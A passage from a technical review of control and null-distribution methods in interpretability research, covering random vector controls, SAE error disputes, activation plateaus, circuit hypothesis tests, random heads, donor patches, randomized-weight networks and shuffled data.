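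Isotropic and covariance-matched vectors can have very different effects. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 entries. Suppose that ten directions account for half of the variance and half of the gradient's squared length, with both spread evenly within those ten directions and within the rest. An isotropic vector has only 1.3% of its squared length in those ten directions, while a covariance-matched vector has about half. The ratio of their mean squared effects is then about 19, so the typical effect of a covariance-matched vector is 4.4 times that of an isotropic one. A component could therefore have four times the effect of the isotropic controls without exceeding the typical effect of a covariance-matched vector.

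### The dispute over SAE errors

This weakness was central to a dispute about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which reconstruct activations imperfectly. If x is the activation and SAE(x) the reconstruction, the error is SAE(x) − x. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from x. The reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer. Gurnee called the errors pathological because the SAE seemed to lose something far more important than the size of its error suggested. The random controls were isotropic, which Gurnee noted might be a problem.

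Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, had meanwhile tried a more realistic control in related experiments. They generated random activations with the mean and covariance of real ones and moved the original activation towards them. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out a flaw in this. Moving a fraction t of the way from x to a target y gives

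x + t(y − x) = (1 − t)x + ty

so the control also fades out the original activation. At the halfway point, half of it is gone. Earlier work had found that removing an SAE feature does much more damage than doubling it, although both move the activation equally far, so this fading could account for much of the control's effect.

Lee and Heimersheim therefore compared five kinds of direction, two of which were new.

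| Name | Vector before scaling | Subtracts the original activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | A random vector with no preferred direction | No |
| Cov-random difference | A random activation with realistic mean and covariance, minus the original | Yes |
| Cov-random mixture (new) | One such random activation minus another | No |
| Real difference | A real activation from other text, minus the original | Yes |
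| Real mixture (new) | One real activation minus another, neither of them the original | No |

One experiment perturbed layer 6 of GPT-2 small at about 2 million token positions and measured the KL divergence of the next-token predictions. The perturbations were up to 101 in length, and two real activations in this layer are about 82 apart on average. Both difference directions had larger effects than the corresponding mixtures. The cov-random mixture had a larger effect than the isotropic vectors, as the covariance argument predicts, and almost the same effect as the real mixture.

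Lee and Heimersheim then reran Gurnee's test. The reconstruction still changed the output far more than an isotropic vector of equal length, but the effects of the two mixtures were generally much closer to the reconstruction's. In layer 6, various kinds of SAEs had nearly the same effect as the cov-random mixture, so most of the anomaly there came from a control that was too weak. The agreement was weaker in other layers, and they do not explain why.

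SAE errors still have more structure than random noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. A mixture has no such relation to the activation because it is drawn independently. If an SAE fails to represent some feature of the text, its error subtracts that feature from the activation, which amounts to a partial ablation. This effect may be one reason the layers differ, and matching length and covariance does not control for it.

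The better control also weakens some evidence in favor of SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along SAE features that were inactive in the given text. Every SAE's features had a larger effect than isotropic vectors, which would suggest that SAEs find directions the model uses. Features from SAEs that use fewer features per activation also had larger effects than the cov-random mixture, but those from some other SAEs had smaller effects. All of these comparisons use averages, and they found the pattern less clear in individual curves.

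Mixtures are the fairer control for steering, which adds a vector and leaves the original activation in place. Patching replaces the original activation, so a difference direction is a closer match because it also removes the original. For the Colosseum patch, the experimenter could take layer 20 values from unrelated sentences and move the original activation towards each by the same distance as the Colosseum patch moved it.

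### Activation plateaus

As a perturbation gets longer, its effect often stays close to zero over some distance and then rises suddenly. Length can therefore matter for such comparisons, even though the first-order formula implies that doubling it would double the effects of both the component and the control. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) describes this pattern for activations moved gradually from one input's value to another's. Most of the path changes little downstream, forming flat parts called activation plateaus, and a rapid change comes somewhere in the middle.

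Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions*, report that plateaus, or stable regions, in the residual stream appear to be much larger than the cells inside which a network is exactly linear. A gradient measured in the middle of a stable region may therefore be a poor guide to where the output will jump.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, measured where the jump occurs. They moved 1,000 activations in layer 1 of GPT-2 small towards real activations from other text and towards random points with the same mean and covariance. At each step they recorded how far the final layer's activation had moved. The steepest rise came at an average perturbation length of 20.6 for real targets and 26.2 for random ones.

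Comparing the real and random targets at a single length can give very different results depending on the length chosen. At a length of 10, neither has much effect in a typical run. At 23, the real target has usually caused its jump and the random target has not, so the ratio of their effects is large. At 40, both jumps are usually over and the ratio is modest again. Varying the length and comparing whole curves is safer, as is comparing the lengths at which each direction causes the same change.

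The experiment also shows that more than covariance distinguishes real activations, since both kinds of target had the same covariance and were about equally far away. Giglemiani and colleagues also built artificial targets from SAE features. When they chose features that were active about as often as those in the original, the jump came at 24.8. When they also reproduced how the features' directions relate to one another, it came at 21.7, close to the figure for real activations.

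The effect of a perturbation also depends on the activation it starts from. Real activations had flatter plateaus around them than random points or any of the artificial activations, so an activation that an earlier intervention has made unnatural may be easier to disrupt. In a patching experiment on a corrupted run, the controls therefore have to start from the same corrupted state as the patch.

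### Matching the angle

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, use plateaus to compare directions without fixing a length in advance. They rotate the activation instead of adding a vector to it. For an activation a and a direction d, a rotation by the angle α gives

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) |a| d⊥ / |d⊥|

where d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a. The length of the activation stays the same. Every direction also moves it by the same distance, 2|a| sin(α/2), and leaves the same share of the original, cos α. At 30 degrees, for example, the activation moves by about half its own length and keeps 87% of the original component. This removes the imbalance between differences and mixtures, because all directions now fade out the original equally.

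They rotated activations in layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B on 30 short prompts and measured the resulting change in the second-to-last layer. To get the contrastive directions, they took at least 30 pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", subtracted the activations within each pair, and averaged the differences. As their strictest control, they applied the same subtraction and averaging to 30 randomly paired activations from web text. The resulting random-difference directions have a realistic covariance, but no concept connects the pairs.

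Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried to use one response threshold for all directions, but the directions differed too much in sensitivity. With KL divergence as the readout, the most responsive direction had about 70 times the response of the least responsive one. Some directions never reached the threshold, and others crossed it after a tiny rotation. They therefore set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the smaller of the two maximum responses. With a 70-fold spread at matched size, the choice of random control can change a result far more than most corrections to the score.

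The response also varied substantially between prompts, but all directions largely shared this variation, so comparing directions within a prompt mostly cancels it. Two concept directions, for wealth and for gender, had a larger effect than the median of ten isotropic directions at every angle for at least 63% of the prompts. If the prompts had been pooled before the comparison, differences in fragility between them would have obscured this result. The isotropic control could still match or exceed the effect of a concept direction on up to 37% of prompts, so a single prompt is weak evidence.

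Their main measure asks whether a direction is special compared with mixtures of itself and another direction. Let α₁ and α₂ be the angles at which two perpendicular directions reach the threshold separately, and α the angle for a mixture with weights cos φ and sin φ. They fit the exponent p in

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

If the two directions are equally sensitive and p is 2, an even mixture reaches the threshold at the same angle as either direction alone. If p is larger, the mixture needs a larger rotation, so the model is more sensitive to either direction alone than to the mixture. The formula divides by each direction's own threshold angle, so a direction cannot get a high p just because the model is easy to disturb along it.

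| Direction | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| SAE features with the most activity | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Directions optimized for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The median p for contrastive directions was 2.30, and the result held in five other models. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily to about 2.

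The effect is consistent but small. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, sin α has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as for a pure direction. That is 4.6% larger at p = 2.3 and 0.8% at p = 2.05. True feature directions may differ more from their mixtures, because imperfect estimates of them would lower p. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions whose cosine similarity to the true ones was about 0.8.

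Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the result as a sign that the network corrects errors by suppressing mixtures, which are mostly interference between features, and letting real features through. They acknowledge that plateaus could have another cause. A high p is also not enough to identify a feature, since their preliminary searches for high-p directions found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

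The random-difference control is still imperfect because its pairs are unrelated snippets of web text, whereas the contrastive prompts were written for the purpose by a language model and are nearly identical within each pair. A closer control would use the contrastive prompts themselves and reverse the subtraction in a random half of the pairs. This would cancel the shared concept but keep the type of text and the similarity within pairs the same.

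### Steering vectors of equal length

Most steering studies still match random directions to the steering vector only in length. Gao and colleagues subtract the effects of random vectors from those of their steering vectors, but they also tested a direction chosen purely for its influence on the answer identifiers. They averaged the gradients of the answer-logit differences over training prompts and scaled the result to the length of the steering vector. Measured in answer probability, this direction had an effect of 0.417 on the original answer identifiers, compared with 0.215 for the steering vector. The gradient direction provides a high reference point alongside the low one from random vectors, and a steering vector that easily beats random vectors may still have only about half its effect.

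Equal length is even less informative across layers. Gao and colleagues scaled their steering vectors to the same length at four depths and measured effects of 0.065 at 50% depth, 0.130 at 62.5%, 0.215 at 75% and 0.160 at 87.5%. They note that this scaling does not equalize the layers' sensitivity, so the effect could peak at 75% because the vector matters most there or because the model is easiest to disturb there. Dividing each effect by the typical absolute effect of random vectors in the same layer would help separate these explanations. Subtracting the random vectors' average signed effect would not, because that average is close to zero for small perturbations.

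Itai and colleagues also made stricter comparisons than the one with random vectors. They computed directions from questions the model should decline and questions it should answer, drawn from unrelated datasets. At equal vector length, these directions had consistently smaller effects than those computed from nearly identical pairs, which suggests that careful pairing isolates something relevant. However, a direction computed from ambiguous questions also changed how often the model declined questions about fictional things, so the directions control declining for more than the reason each was meant to capture.

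### Removing SAE features of equal size

A random direction is a poor control for removing an SAE feature because, unlike the feature, it is not part of the activation. Removing other active features is a closer match.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a size-matched control in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, a study of whether a model's written reasoning uses the same internal concepts as its direct answers. They ran each question with and without written reasoning and noted which SAE features were active at the answer position in both runs. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. For the control, they removed features that were active only in the direct run, picking them at random until their combined vector was about as long as that of the shared features. The control therefore uses the same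 prompt and token, and removes a vector of about the same length. The results on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, were as follows.

| Model | Fall, shared features | Fall, control features | Average number of shared features | Average number available as controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.924 | 0.139 | 51.1 | 48.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.810 | 0.069 | 52.8 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.795 | 0.066 | 48.1 | 51.9 |
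| Gemma-2-2B | 0.479 | 0.076 | 38.2 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.371 | 0.173 | 13.5 | 5.2 |

The control effects are close to zero in Gemma-2-9B, as Wang and colleagues describe them, but in Llama-3.1-8B the control accounts for nearly half of the raw effect. The Llama control is also the least reliable. If the features' directions are roughly perpendicular, five features must be about 1.6 times as strong as the 13.5 shared ones for their sum to have the same length. Repeated draws from so few features are also nearly identical, so they cannot provide much of a null distribution.

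Strength is the main alternative explanation even in the other models. Wang and colleagues also removed as many features as there were shared ones, choosing the strongest in the direct run whether or not they were shared. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the probability by 0.935, compared with 0.924 for the shared features. They see this as a sign that the shared features are nearly as powerful as the strongest ones. It could equally mean that the shared features mostly are the strongest ones, in which case being shared may add little.

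Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed features that respond to a single word, one at a time. Each control was a random feature from the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose average activation, when active, was within a factor of two of the tested feature's. In 178 of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing the single-word features lowered the logit of their word significantly more than removing the controls did. The difference remained among the quarter of features with the weakest activations, so activation strength is unlikely to explain it.

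Cho and colleagues match the tested feature and its control by activation but not by token. They remove a feature only where it is active, and two features are usually active at different tokens, which may differ in fragility. Averaging over many features reduces this problem unless single-word features tend to be active at unusually fragile tokens. In addition, equal activations give perturbations of equal length only if the features' direction vectors are equally long.

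Another concern is that Cho and colleagues selected features whose directions resemble a word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input. Such a direction might affect the word's logit whatever the model uses it for. They therefore compared these features with others that were similarly aligned with an embedding, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases, though it was often small. In Gemma-2-2B with one family of SAEs, removing a single-word feature lowered the logit by an average of 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter.

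### From the weakest control to the strictest

Each of the following controls should act on the same prompt, layer and token as the tested perturbation. A control should remove part of the original activation only if the tested perturbation does.

1. **Isotropic vectors of equal length.** A larger effect than theirs supports the claim that the size of the perturbation alone does not explain the result.
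2. **Covariance-matched vectors of equal length.** These support the claim that the effect exceeds that of ordinary variation between activations.
3. **Random-difference directions.** They show that averaging differences between real activations is not enough, and that the choice of pairs matters.
4. **Contrastive pairs with half of the subtractions reversed.** These rule out the type of text and the similarity within pairs, which leaves the concept that the pairs share.
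5. **Directions for other concepts or, in ablations, other active features whose combined vector is equally long.** These support the claim that the effect belongs to this concept or feature and is not common to everything the model represents.
6. **Directions for other concepts, scaled to cause equal disturbance on unrelated prompts.** This adds the scaling that Luo and colleagues used for their controls. It supports the claim that the direction affects the behavior in question more than its general disruptiveness would predict.

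## Null distributions from random components, circuits and networks

Researchers compare a circuit or a group of attention heads with other sets of the same size, with activations from unrelated prompts, or with whole networks with random weights. A random direction cannot serve as the control because a circuit or a group of heads is a set of parts. Each comparison produces one number for the tested set and a list of numbers for the controls.

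### How many controls a p-value needs

If k of B controls had an effect at least as extreme as the tested component's, the empirical p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

which is the formula Luo and colleagues used for steering vectors. If the component is nothing special, its effect is one more draw from the same pool and is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. The chance of coming first is then 1/(B + 1), and the chance of coming in the top three is 3/(B + 1). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical standards, points out that this guarantee holds for any number of controls. But five controls cannot give a p-value below 0.167, even if the component beats all of them by a huge margin. It takes 19 controls to reach 0.05 and 100 to reach about 0.01.

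The guarantee fails if the researcher chose the component because its effect was large. Someone who measures all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and then tests the strongest one will always find that it has a larger effect than random heads.

The title of *Dead Salmons* refers to a related mistake. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis tested many spots in the fish's brain without correcting for their number, it found some whose signal seemed to predict the emotional situations. *Dead Salmons* deliberately repeated the mistake with BERT, an early language model, after giving it random weights. The uncorrected analysis still found internal directions that correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive.

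At a threshold of 0.05, about seven of 144 heads would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00035 here, so each head would need at least 2,879 controls to be able to pass. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass, rather than the chance of getting any false positives.

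*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) corrects for testing many heads at once. Each prompt contained groups of three tokens in which the third repeated either the first or the second, and the model had to complete another group by the same rule. Wessel patched each head's output from one prompt into another that had either the other rule or swapped tokens. She then measured how far the model's output shifted towards the answer expected if the head carried that difference. For the null distribution, she randomly flipped the sign of each prompt pair's score, averaged the scores for each head and kept only the largest average across all heads. She repeated this 5,000 times. A head passed if its real average exceeded 95% of these maxima, which keeps the chance of any false positive at about 5%. In Gemma-2-2B, 29 of 208 heads passed when the prompts contained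 ten examples.

The test rejects the hypothesis that a head's scores are symmetric around zero, but it includes no control perturbations. Wessel kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, so a patch that merely damaged the model would also raise the score by shrinking the original answer's lead. A head can therefore pass the test because its position is fragile.

### Six circuits and three ideal properties

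*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied formal tests to six published circuits. Two come from Tracr models, so the correct circuit is known. The other four come from trained transformers: the indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and the induction and docstring circuits in small attention-only models.

| Circuit | Task | Share of inputs on which the circuit outscores the model | p-value for independence | Minimal? |
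|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | Reverse a short sequence | Identical scores | 1.000 | Yes |
| Tracr, proportion | Compute the share of x's so far | Identical scores | 1.000 | Yes |
| Induction | Repeat what followed an earlier occurrence | 0.03 | 0.669 | Yes |
| Indirect object | Name the person who receives something | 0.24 | 0.01 | No |
| Greater-than | Complete a year later than a given one | 0.07 | 0.000 | No |
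| Docstring | Name the next argument of a Python function | 0.10 | 0.01 | Unclear |

In the equivalence test, a circuit that fully reproduces the model should outscore it about half the time. Shi and colleagues accepted any rate from 40% to 60%, but all four discovered circuits fell far short of that range.

The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores still depend on the full model's. If the circuit does all the computation for the task, the two sets of scores should be independent. To build the null distribution, Shi and colleagues shuffled the model's scores across inputs and measured the dependence again. Of the four circuits, only the induction circuit passed. They calculated the p-value without adding 1 to the numerator and denominator, so it can be exactly zero.

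To test minimality, they needed to know how much the score changes when an edge that does nothing is removed. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change in score. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. They then looked for edges of the original circuit whose removal had an effect that did not differ significantly from these reference removals, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges. About half of the greater-than circuit's edges and 20% of the indirect-object circuit's could be removed without loss of faithfulness. The main results list the docstring circuit as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the reference edges.

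The minimality test has a well-matched null because the tested and reference edges belong to nearly the same working circuit and the prompts are the same. However, it assumes that a random path is useless. When all the reference effects are close to zero, an edge with a tiny effect can also pass. Shi and colleagues give this as the reason they could still remove some docstring edges.

In the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes unless the test detects a deviation from the ideal, so a small or noisy data set makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real deviation. The induction circuit may have passed the independence test partly because its data set had only 40 sequences.

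### One hundred random circuits

Shi and colleagues also used easier tests that compare each discovered circuit with 100 random ones. They built each random circuit by following random paths from the model's input to its output until the paths contained enough edges. The sufficiency test checks whether the discovered circuit is more faithful to the full model than at least 90% of such random circuits. To pass at a significance level of 0.05, it has to beat at least 96 of the 100 sampled.

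At this number of draws, the empirical p-value sets the same threshold, because four random circuits that do as well give p = 5/101, or just under 0.05. The two tests diverge with more draws. With 10,000 random circuits, a circuit that beat 90.5% of them would pass the sufficiency test, but its p-value would be about 0.095.

The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the edges. So although all four circuits failed the equivalence test, this does not mean that they are arbitrary parts of the network.

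The partial-necessity test checks whether removing the candidate circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. The result depends on where the random circuits come from. All four discovered circuits passed when Shi and colleagues drew the random circuits from edges outside the candidate, but the docstring circuit failed when they drew them from the whole model.

A random circuit drawn from the whole model can include some of the candidate's own edges. This overlap is likely in the docstring model, which has only four layers. If every edge in the candidate is essential, removing even a few of them does about as much damage as removing all of them. Comparing the candidate with circuits from outside it tests whether its edges matter more than the others, while comparing it with circuits from the whole model tests whether a random removal of that size would rarely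 do as much damage.

Shi and colleagues then increased the size of the random circuits, expecting that removing them would eventually do more damage than removing the candidate. For the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the candidate alone. This happened when they replaced the removed values with values from an edited prompt, but not with zeros.

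In the indirect-object task, replacing only some of the model's values can plausibly do more damage than replacing all of them. The edited prompt contains three new names, so when the whole model runs on values from that prompt, nothing favors either original name and the logit difference should be near zero. If only the candidate runs on edited values, the rest of the network still processes the original names and can favor the wrong one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues observed such a shift in the heads outside this circuit. Because damage does not always grow with the amount removed, larger random circuits are not always a harder test.

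### When random circuits are too easy to beat

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using inputs made of rarer or more common tokens. Each circuit beat all 100 random sets with the same number of edges, so each has a p-value of 0.0099. All 75 would pass a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 0.05, but none could pass a Bonferroni correction, which would require 1,499 random sets per circuit.

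This null is probably too easy to beat, because the random edges did not have to connect to one another. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits kept about 2.8% of 80,581 edges. A uniform random set of that size contains all three edges of any particular three-edge chain about once in 46,000 draws. Most random sets will therefore break the chains that copying depends on and fail, whether or not the extracted circuit is special.

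The paper has evidence that connections matter this much. It also selected edges by a gradient score, which rates each edge separately and can leave the chosen edges disconnected. In models larger than 160 million parameters, these circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size found by the paper's main search method recovered 79% to 99%. Since even edges chosen by score can perform this badly, edges drawn uniformly at random have almost no chance of performing well.

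Another comparison in the paper avoids the problem by adding edges to a set that already works. The set contained the edges shared by the circuits for every type of input. Adding edges found for only one type raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, but adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1% to 3%.

Outperforming random edges also does not show that a circuit is the only one for its task. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits extracted from the same type of input shared on average 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different types of input. A researcher who compared a circuit for rare tokens with one for common tokens might conclude that the model processes them differently. The right null for that claim is the difference between two circuits extracted from the same type of input, which is nearly as large.

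Random sets of heads can be much harder to beat. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a network that classifies particle jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The paper compared a six-head circuit with 200 random six-head sets, switching off all other heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the circuit scored 0.953. The random sets averaged 0.869 with a standard deviation of 0.125, and eight of them did at least as well as the circuit. This gives a p-value of 9/201, or 0.045. The z-score is only 0.67, which would put the circuit at about the 75th percentile if the random scores were normally distributed, but its actual rank was the 96th. Some random sets scored below 0.65, which raised the standard deviation.

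Comparisons with random circuits can also mislead when they don't control for circuit size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how often pairs of defensible analyses of a circuit led to different conclusions. Across all circuit sizes, conclusions conflicted in 73% of pairs for discovered circuits and 68% for random ones, so the discovered circuits looked less stable. But random circuits with more than 1,000 edges made the null look more stable, because each touches all 156 of the model's heads and MLPs and so leads to the same conclusion. Among circuits of equal size, the rates were 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones.

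### Random heads

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads that tend to focus on the same inputs. To test whether each group mattered, Xu zeroed its outputs and compared the rise in loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token) with the rise from zeroing five random sets of the same number of heads.

| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss, group | Change in loss, random sets | z-score |
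|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.8 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | 2.1 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36.4 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 2.0 |
| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −5.6 |

In the first four rows, the group raised the loss more than all five random sets did, so each has a p-value of 0.167. The z-scores range from 1.8 to 36.4 only because the random sets vary more in some cases than in others. As Xu notes, the effect with a z-score of 36.4 is smaller than the first one in the table. A stronger claim requires assuming that the control effects follow a normal distribution. Even then, a standard deviation estimated from five values is so uncertain that a z-score of 1.95 corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.075, not 0.026. Xu's rule also allows one of the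 five controls to match the group, which would make the p-value 0.33.

The choice of layers may explain part of the contrast. For the synthetic text, Xu drew the random heads from the same layers as the group, and zeroing them did substantial damage. The general procedure draws them from anywhere outside the group, and on natural text zeroing them slightly improved the loss. The natural-text groups came from the first few layers, so a high z-score may partly mean that early layers are easier to disrupt. Drawing the random heads from those layers would settle the question. A separate weakness of the synthetic results is that OLMo 1B answered only 1% of those prompts correctly before any ablation.

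The OLMoE group shows why the direction of an effect matters. Zeroing the group improved predictions much more than zeroing random heads did. The absolute size of this effect is far outside the null distribution, but the group cannot be a circuit that the model needs for those predictions.

Wessel tested whether a circuit's heads could restore accuracy, using random heads as a control. She took the outputs of the circuit's heads from a prompt with ten examples and patched them into a prompt with one. In Gemma-2-2B, this raised accuracy on one of the two rules from 16.5% to 87.5%. Patching the same number of random heads at the same positions lowered it from 16.5% to 9%. Arbitrary damage rarely produces a correct answer, so a rise in accuracy is less likely than a fall to result from fragility.

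Still, Wessel drew the random heads from those that had failed her significance test. The comparison shows that the weaker heads cannot replace the circuit, which the first test had already made likely. She also reports a single accuracy for each random control, so readers cannot tell how much accuracy would vary between sets of heads.

### Activations from other prompts

A researcher can keep the heads and positions fixed and change only the prompt that supplies the activations, called the donor. Wessel compared donors with matching tokens to donors with the same rule but entirely different tokens. She patched only the heads that, by her account, apply the rule. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the prompt with one example rose from 59.5% to 83% with either kind of donor. In Gemma-2-2B, it rose from 16.5% to 70.5% with matching tokens and to 54% with different ones. These heads therefore carry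 mostly information about the rule, though in Gemma they also carry some about particular tokens.

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, used donors to test what a successful patch had transferred. The prompts redefined a familiar word, for example by stating that "small" means "big", and then asked for a synonym of "small". The word's usual meaning reduced the lead of the newly correct answer, "big", over a distractor such as "tiny". To restore the lead, Wang replaced "small" with a word that has little meaning of its own and copied activations from this neutral prompt at three positions: the defined word, its new meaning and the later question. On a scale where 0 is the original conflict and 1 is the neutral prompt, average recovery ranged from 0.92 to 1.06 across five models.

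For the control, Wang took all three activations from a different item's neutral prompt, using 50 random pairings per model. Average recovery fell to between −0.58 and −4.16, and was negative even for the best pairing in each model. The empirical p-value is therefore 1/51, or about 0.02, for each model. When he replaced only the activation at the new meaning, recovery fell in all 142 cases.

These controls closely match the tested patch because they use real activations at the same positions of the same prompt. The correct patch lowered the distractor's logit by 3.1 to 11.1, but the unrelated donors lowered it by 5.3 to 13.7. A researcher who looked only at the distractor might have credited the patch with suppressing the old meaning, although any donor lowered the distractor's logit at least as much. Only the effect on the right answer was specific to the correct patch, which alone largely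 preserved that answer's logit in four of the five models and lowered it much less than the donors did in the fifth.

As Wang acknowledges, the donors are flawed too, because they usually come from items with a different correct answer and can push the model towards that answer. When they do, some of the gap between the correct patch and the donors comes from spoofing, meaning damage from misleading information. Donors with the same correct answer would separate this damage from the rest of the gap.

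### Networks with random weights

*Sanity checks for saliency maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones and found that some saliency maps still looked plausible. Such a map cannot be good evidence of what the network learned, because randomizing the weights removed everything it had learned.

*Dead Salmons* turns this check into a test. The researcher applies the whole method to the trained network and to B randomized ones, scores each explanation and calculates the empirical p-value. The score could be faithfulness for a circuit, or the correlation between saliency scores and the measured effects of interventions for a saliency method. Because the method also searches each randomized network, it has the same opportunity to find a good explanation there. Comparing a circuit with random circuits in the same trained network doesn't provide this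 control, because the method searched for the first circuit but the others were not selected.

The paper demonstrates the test with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT detected the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The words themselves already contain much of this information, and it remains after passing through random layers.

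Another experiment in the paper kept the word embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomized only the later layers. A probe explained about 45% of the variance in places' latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the random layers. By the last layers, the probe did clearly better on the trained model than on the randomized ones. Comparing the trained model with guessing instead would have credited those layers with geographical information that the embeddings already supplied.

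*Dead Salmons* lists several alternatives to randomizing all the weights:

- Reinitializing a single block tests whether a finding depends on what that block learned.
- Rotating the activations at one layer at random keeps their lengths and the angles between them, but breaks their relation to the later layers.
- A partly trained checkpoint tests whether the finding appears only after further training.
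- Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe would find a pattern in any labeling of the same data.

Several of these require no retraining and cost at most one run of the network.

A randomized network's margins and gradients differ from the trained model's on every input, so comparing against it does not control for how easily the trained model was disturbed at a particular token. A component could have a larger effect than its counterparts in all 100 randomized networks and still have no more effect than an average head in its own network.

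### Shuffling the data

Shuffled data have a longer history in statistics. Permutation importance, which is common with random forests, shuffles one feature's values across the data set and measures how far accuracy falls. Altmann and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance*, added a null distribution because features with many possible values can seem important even when they are irrelevant. They repeatedly shuffled the outcomes, trained a new model and recalculated every feature's importance. A feature counts as important only if its original score stands out from its scores on shuffled outcomes.

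Giles Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, objected to shuffling correlated features separately. Shuffling height but not weight can give a toddler's weight to someone two meters tall. The model has no training data for such people, so its errors partly reflect how it extrapolates, and correlated features look too important. Masked images are unnatural inputs in the same way. The three recommend shuffling a feature only among similar cases, or retraining the model without that feature's information. Shuffling the outcomes, as Altmann does, leaves the correlations between features intact, but each importance score still comes from shuffling a single feature, so the objection applies to the scores themselves.

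Shuffling can also produce a null distribution that almost any result would exceed. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied networks trained to solve differential equations. They looked for sparse autoencoder features whose activity over space and time matched a physical quantity, such as the steepness of a shock wave. When they shuffled that quantity's values across the grid, every quantity they tested passed with a z-score above 5.

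Neighboring points have similar values in a physical field and in almost any network's activations, so two such smooth patterns can correlate strongly by accident. Shuffling destroys the smoothness that makes these accidental correlations possible. The test therefore rejects only the hypothesis, which nobody believed, that the quantity has no spatial order.

Patil and colleagues replaced this null with five untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations, which also produce smooth patterns. To count, a result had to exceed the 95th percentile of these networks' scores. For the Burgers equation, which describes how shocks form and spread, a probe explained 66% of the variance in the diffusion term, while 95% of the null networks explained less than 8%. They also predicted in advance five such results for three new equations, and all five held. The null sets had only 20 networks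 for the first equations and 23 for the new ones, so no single p-value could fall below about 0.04.

### The hypothesis behind each null

| Null | Hypothesis that a result can reject | Does it hold the moment fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges of equal number | Any set of this many edges would do as well | Same prompts, but different places in the network |
| Random connected circuits, whole model | Any connected circuit of this size would do as well | Same prompts, but different places |
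| Random connected circuits, outside the candidate | The other edges matter as much as the candidate's | Same prompts, but different places |
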